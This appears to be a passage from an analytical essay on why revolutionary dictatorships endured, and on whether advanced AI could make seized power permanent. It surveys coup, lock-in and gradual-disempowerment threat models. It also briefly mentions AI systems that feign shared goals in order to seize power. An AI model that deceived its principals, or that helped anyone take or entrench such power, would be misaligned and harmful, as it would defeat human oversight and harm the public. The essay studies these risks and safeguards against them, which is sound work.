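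Armed revolutionaries who take power tend to keep it. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found that about 70 per cent of the dictatorships born of social revolutions since 1900 had lasted at least 30 years, compared with about a fifth of other dictatorships. They argue that radical policies provoke a war with enemies at home or abroad. Some revolutionary governments lose that war, but those that survive come out of it with united leaders, a loyal army and no organised opposition.

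Some of these governments also treated their founders much better than Stalin did. Vietnam's communist leaders fought each other for influence, but most of the leading figures died of natural causes. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for nearly half a century and handed power to his brother, although he had imprisoned Huber Matos, one of his own commanders, for 20 years. These cases are more encouraging for would-be revolutionaries than for the public, because neither country has had a competitive national election since.

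Communists who won elections and governed under constitutions they could not simply rewrite behaved quite differently. The Indian state of Kerala elected a communist government in 1957. The national government dismissed it two years later, and communist-led coalitions have since won and lost office there many times. In Moldova, the Party of Communists won 71 of the 101 seats in parliament in 2001. After protests over an earlier vote, it lost its majority in a repeat election in July 2009 and went into opposition. Neither government is a perfect comparison with Lenin's, because Kerala has no army and Moldova's communists accepted a market economy.

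Mikhail Gorbachev is an exception of another kind, because he used central power to weaken the centre. After becoming general secretary in 1985, he replaced many officials, as Stalin had, but he then allowed contested elections and gave up the party's legal monopoly on power. He also let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989. Soviet troops killed protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius while he was in office, and he had hoped to save the Soviet Union, but he could have fought much harder to keep his powers.

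Gorbachev shows that a closed system can produce a reformer, but the Soviet people waited nearly 70 years after the closure of the Assembly for one, and they had no way to choose him. Their new freedom didn't last long in Russia, where Vladimir Putin has ruled since the end of 1999 and has removed most of the checks on his own power.

### Seizure, ideology, war or weak institutions

Marxist ideology may have made these dictatorships more likely. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Singer's short introduction to Marx argues that Marx refused on principle to plan how a communist government would work, because he thought history would sort it out once capitalism had gone. His followers had to improvise when people still wanted more than their share. Willoughby, by contrast, credits Marx and Engels with quite precise ideas about socialist institutions. He declines to judge those ideas by the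 Bolshevik record because the circumstances were so difficult.

Marx did suggest ways to control officials. In 1871 he praised the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, for paying its officials workmen's wages and letting voters recall them. Lenin repeated both ideas just before he took power. But once the Bolsheviks had closed the Constituent Assembly and taken control of the soviets, nobody was left who could make them put those ideas into practice.

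Non-Marxist revolutionaries have also turned on one another. The French revolutionaries guillotined Danton and then Robespierre in 1794. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the country's first elected president had to flee, and the new government executed Sadegh Ghotbzadeh, who had flown home from exile on the same plane as Ayatollah Khomeini. Marxism may have affected whom the communist governments killed and how many, but it can't be the only cause of the killings.

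War is another plausible explanation, since the Bolsheviks faced armies that wanted to destroy them. Finland, which had belonged to the Russian Empire until December 1917, had its own civil war in 1918. The Whites won with German help, and around 20,000 defeated Reds were executed or died in prison camps. Yet Finland held a free election the next year, in which the Social Democrats, the party of most of the Reds, won 80 of the 200 seats. By the end of 1926 they led a government. Finland had elected a parliament by universal suffrage since 1907, whereas Russia's tsar had repeatedly dissolved a much weaker one. The Whites had also been defending an existing government rather than overthrowing one.

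Good institutions help, but a determined party with enough outside support can overcome them. Czechoslovakia had been a democracy for 20 years before the Nazis broke it up. Its communists came first in a fair election in 1946, with 38 per cent of the vote, and joined a coalition. In February 1948, with Soviet backing and control of the police, they took all real power from the other parties. Four years later they hanged Rudolf Slánský, the party's general secretary during the takeover, and ten other people, most of them senior officials.

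Nepal comes closest to showing the effect of seizing power separately from the other causes. Its Maoists fought a ten-year civil war in a poor country with weak institutions and a king who had taken over the government. In 2006 they signed a peace agreement instead of capturing the state. They won the most seats in the 2008 election, and their leader became prime minister. He resigned the next year after failing to remove the head of the army, and the party came a distant third in the 2013 election. Nepal's Maoists shared Mao's ideology and had also fought a long war, but they had never gained control of the army or got rid of the parties that could defeat them.

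## Whether advanced AI weakens the lessons of the record

No twentieth-century ruler made total control last. Foreign armies drove Hitler and Pol Pot from power, and Stalin's and Mao's successors undid much of what they had inherited. All these rulers were mortal, needed millions of people to carry out their orders, and poorly understood what their economies could produce. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might escape some of these limits. If so, the record makes lasting control look harder than it would be for such a ruler.

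Writers who worry that advanced AI weakens the lessons of the record have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and public administration, and can also do physical work through robots. How much such AI would weaken those lessons depends on why earlier attempts at central control failed.

### Successors and foreign examples

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In extracts published in 2005 on the economics website Econlib, Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was just lucky.

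Caplan's answer depends on succession. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, but the Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after a dictator died and less committed leaders took over. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks this happened because the new leaders knew that freer countries were doing better. A regime could hide such facts from its future leaders by cutting itself off, but then it would fall behind its rivals. If it let future leaders learn from abroad, they might stop believing in the system. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma".

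The dilemma would disappear if there were no freer countries. Caplan told the Utilitarian Podcast that he took much of this from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three closed superstates divide most of the world and none has to fear falling behind. A world government would not have to fear this either. He thinks it would raise the risk of a crushing tyranny from very slight to at least medium, and that such a tyranny might last tens of thousands of years. He also expects uniting the world would take at least one more world war.

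In a chapter passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. He particularly worries that exaggerated fears of some other catastrophe could lead countries to unite, and that the union could then become totalitarian. This directly challenges the safety argument for a singleton.

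North Korea only partly fits Caplan's theory. Its ruling family has passed on power twice, and Kim Jong-un went to school in Switzerland, but he did not become a reformer. Isolation has left the country far poorer than South Korea, as the dilemma implies. Yet the regime has survived, and Caplan suspects that nuclear weapons have made it close to immortal, so a dictatorship can apparently survive falling behind other countries if they are afraid to invade it.

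Caplan thought that the most dangerous technologies would be those that helped dictators with succession. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he gives the example of genetic testing, which a regime might use to screen out people inclined to doubt it. He has dismissed worries about AI itself as much less pressing than nuclear war. But AI might solve the succession problem more completely than genetic testing could. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals after he died.

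AI could also weaken the other half of the dilemma. A closed country that used AIs as researchers could keep up with foreign science without sending its future leaders abroad to study. But foreign countries would have AI too, and unless the ruler had overtaken them all, they could still outcompete him, shelter his opponents or go to war with him.

### Ageing states

States also break down for reasons unrelated to a ruler's death. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studied how long premodern states lasted, using methods normally applied to human deaths and machine failures. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*,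 the study covered 324 states over five millennia and found similar patterns in Europe, China and the Americas.

The researchers suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, but their method shows only when states ended, not why. An article on Resilience mentions that an earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of premodern states that bears on Caplan's fear of a world without rivals. In the model, the largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they did not last correspondingly long. All of them collapsed from within, after running out of positions for their growing elites. The model assumes that agrarian states break down this way, so the result is only as reliable as that assumption, but it does show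 how a state could be safe from conquest and still fragile.

An AI-run state would have no trouble with frustrated candidates for office if machines held the offices. It might also predict droughts and plan for them. It could still become more complex and harder to repair, as Hanson fears a world government would.

Even if a state's risk of ending stops rising with age, that risk would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million per year for the state to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human institution has had a risk nearly that low, so anyone who expects permanent control has to explain why AI would lower it so much.

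However, what a state stood for can outlast it. Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than 300 years, but China had emperors for more than 2,000. MacAskill is more concerned about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does, and a study of when states ended provides little evidence about how long their values lasted.

### Rulers who need nobody

Every dictator so far has needed followers. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

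Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this restraint. Military force needs soldiers, government needs officials, and the economy needs workers, so power is spread across society even in a dictatorship. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all this work, that person would no longer need anyone's support. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little, because the ruler would not depend on the people taking part. The danger would extend to established democracies, where coups have been rare.

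The paper also argues that precautions could make this risk very low. For example, governments could require official AI systems to obey the law, buy military systems from several suppliers, and make sure no single person commands enough military systems to stage a coup. These measures would try to artificially preserve a restraint that used to exist because armies were made up of people.

The communist purges showed that people who win power together often lose it to one of the group. AI could make that winner safer and the others less safe. In the earlier example, an ally of the dictator valued a successful coup at 100 and a failed one at nothing. If a coup has an even chance of success, the dictator must give the ally a position worth at least 50 to keep him from rebelling. If machines guard the dictator and cut that chance to 2 per cent, a position worth 2 is enough.

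Stalin could have almost any official shot, but he then had to promote someone else to do the job. A ruler with AI officials could give the job to a machine, and Davidson and his co-authors warn that AI might replace even the people who supported a coup. If ten people plan to take power together and the machines will obey only one of them, the other nine will lose their influence as soon as the machines work. They would have to insist on shared control before then, while that person still needs their help.

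The fact that most old Bolsheviks lost control is therefore a weaker argument against seizing power for someone who would personally command the machines, but a stronger one for everyone else who might join in. The public has no reason to be reassured, because AI would not make a decent person more likely to win power, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Followers who can refuse an order are also some protection against a cruel ruler.

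A ruler who handed every administrative job to AI might not be safe either. He would be taking much the same risk as Stalin's colleagues took when they made him general secretary. Davidson and his co-authors note that AI systems that only appeared to share a coup leader's goals might help him take power and then take it from him.

### Planning with more powerful computers

AI might also make central planning work better. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in "Why Technology Favors Tyranny" (2018) that trying to concentrate all information in one place was the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but could become the main advantage of later ones. Machine learning tends to improve with more data, and a government that ignored privacy could collect more than any company. A government might also obtain the local knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to record for companies.

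Some economists doubt that advanced AI weakens these lessons, because they think computing power was never the main difficulty in central planning. Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley defend Mises's position in the calculation debate in "Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence" (2023). They argue that data describe what people have already done, whereas investment depends on judgements about what people will want later, and that in a market people back competing judgements with their own money. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues in "Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence" (2020) that people would still have reasons to give planners false information. They would also change their behaviour in response to the plan, which would make the AI's training data less useful.

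The economy would also become harder to plan, because companies and households would use their own AI to invent more products and revise their plans more often. By Shalizi's formula, a planner with a thousand times more computing power could handle only about seven times as many products as before. Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that anything that classifies objects has to be more complex than the objects themselves. If he was right, no planning computer could fully model an economy that contained many computers like it.

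This objection is persuasive if the planner lets everyone else use AI freely and wants to match what a market would produce. But a dictator might keep the best systems for himself and plan a much simpler economy. Even Spyros Samothrakis, who advocates planning by computer, concludes in "Artificial Intelligence and Modern Planned Economies" (2024) that a planned economy would have to look very different from a market economy and concentrate on basic goods, such as tools and processed materials, that people could adapt for themselves.

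Soviet planning worked best when the leaders wanted large amounts of a few things, such as steel and tanks. A ruler who did not depend on human workers might mostly want power stations, chips and robots, and could ignore people's preferences about consumer goods such as coats. AI could therefore make planning effective enough to keep a dictator in power long before it made planning work well for the people he ruled.

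In the very long run, the planner's task might also get easier. MacAskill expects that civilisation could eventually reach "technological maturity", when people and machines have discovered almost everything useful. New inventions would then stop disrupting the plan. Mises had conceded that planners could manage without market prices in an economy where nothing changed.

### How control might become permanent

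Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out the main mechanism for lasting control in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), which MacAskill retells in his essay for Forethought. In their scenario, one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The AGIs that do the everyday work may change as they learn, so the regime periodically reloads the original and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

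Copying protects information extremely well. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between inspections, and the regime trusts whatever most of the copies contain. With three copies, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about three in a million. With five, the chance that three or more are corrupted is about one in 100 million. Human institutions have nothing comparable, because each generation has to teach the next. But the calculation assumes that copies are corrupted independently, and a mistake in the original would appear in every copy.

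MacAskill describes several other ways values might stop changing. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, he might have lived indefinitely, and he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design their subjects, most of whom would probably be AIs, to approve of the regime, which would then need no secret police. Even without a dictator, parents might give their children the moral views of the day, and believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs.

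MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and attributes most of this to causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. A one-third chance that events this century settle which it will be would lower the expected variance to about 0.17. Events certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in either direction, would lower it by the same amount. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a good or a bad outcome, and it doesn't mean that he sees a one-in-three chance of world dictatorship.

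Rulers could secure permanent power in stages. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can at first guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the decisive moment might come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

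Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. The table compares three regimes, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade. The first faces the same risk in every later decade. For the other two, the risk applies to periods that each last twice as long as the one before. The second regime's risk stays at 10 per cent per period, while the third's halves with each new period.

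| Years in power | 10% risk every decade | 10% risk every period | Risk halves every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 1,270 | 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| 1.3 million | practically 0 | 17% | 81% |

Dictators have usually resembled the regime with a constant risk, or fared worse because they age. MacAskill's argument works only if AI moves them towards the last column. A regime in the middle column could still rule for an extraordinarily long time, but it would almost certainly fall eventually.

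### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes in his earlier argument about lock-in, from the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and suppresses everything else. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition gradually favours whichever values spread best.

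Hanson argues that immortality alone produces neither a takeover nor stable values. He finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and software decays even though it never dies. He thinks a takeover is plausible only if a single AI suddenly gets far ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. Even then, he expects the winner to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

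Protecting against one of these processes can encourage the other. MacAskill would like some central limits on competition, partly to give humanity time to reflect. Hanson replies that a central power able to impose those limits might lock in its own values, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under free competition.

MacAskill's 2025 essay answers part of this. Hanson was criticising an argument that seemed to rely on immortality, but the essay explains how rulers might keep an AGI's goals fixed. It also separates world domination from "defence-dominance", where territory is so much easier to defend than to conquer that several powers could each keep their share for ever.

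Hanson's comparison with software still points to a real difficulty, because an unchanging rule has to apply to a changing world. American judges read the same constitution but disagree about what it implies for electronic surveillance. An AGI enforcing a rule about "persons" would eventually have to decide whether a digital mind counted as one. If the AGI learned enough about the new world to answer well, its interpretation of the rule might drift. The regime could keep consulting the original AGI instead, but that system would know nothing about what had changed.

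80,000 Hours is also sceptical, and roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at below 1 per cent. It assumes that even if technology makes permanent rule possible and a dictator tries to achieve it, he has only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. Mobile phones and encrypted messages have helped protesters to organise, and later technologies might help them too. These figures are guesses, as Caplan's are.

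A regime could do lasting damage even if it eventually fell. Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out than to recover. A thousand-year tyranny that used up the planet's resources might qualify.

### Concentration without a seizure

Power might also become concentrated through ordinary growth and trade. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. After 15 years it would produce more than 90 per cent of the world's output, without having broken a treaty or threatened anyone. But other countries would probably copy its technology or buy shares in its companies long before then.

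Settling space might make such a lead permanent, which is why MacAskill has suggested a temporary ban on it. He thinks star systems may be very easy to defend, so their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favour the richest bidders, and even a principled system for sharing them out might contain a mistake that nobody could later correct.

Nobody has to want this result. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies then has less reason to worry about what voters think, and voters have less power to stop the next step. Each decision may look sensible to the person making it, but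 together they may leave control with a small group of owners, or with no human beings at all.

Rules against coups would do little to prevent this, since nobody would have staged one. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse". Governments funded by oil don't need much from their citizens, and many have neglected or oppressed them. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of it in 1969, and its voters still choose the government that decides how to spend the money.
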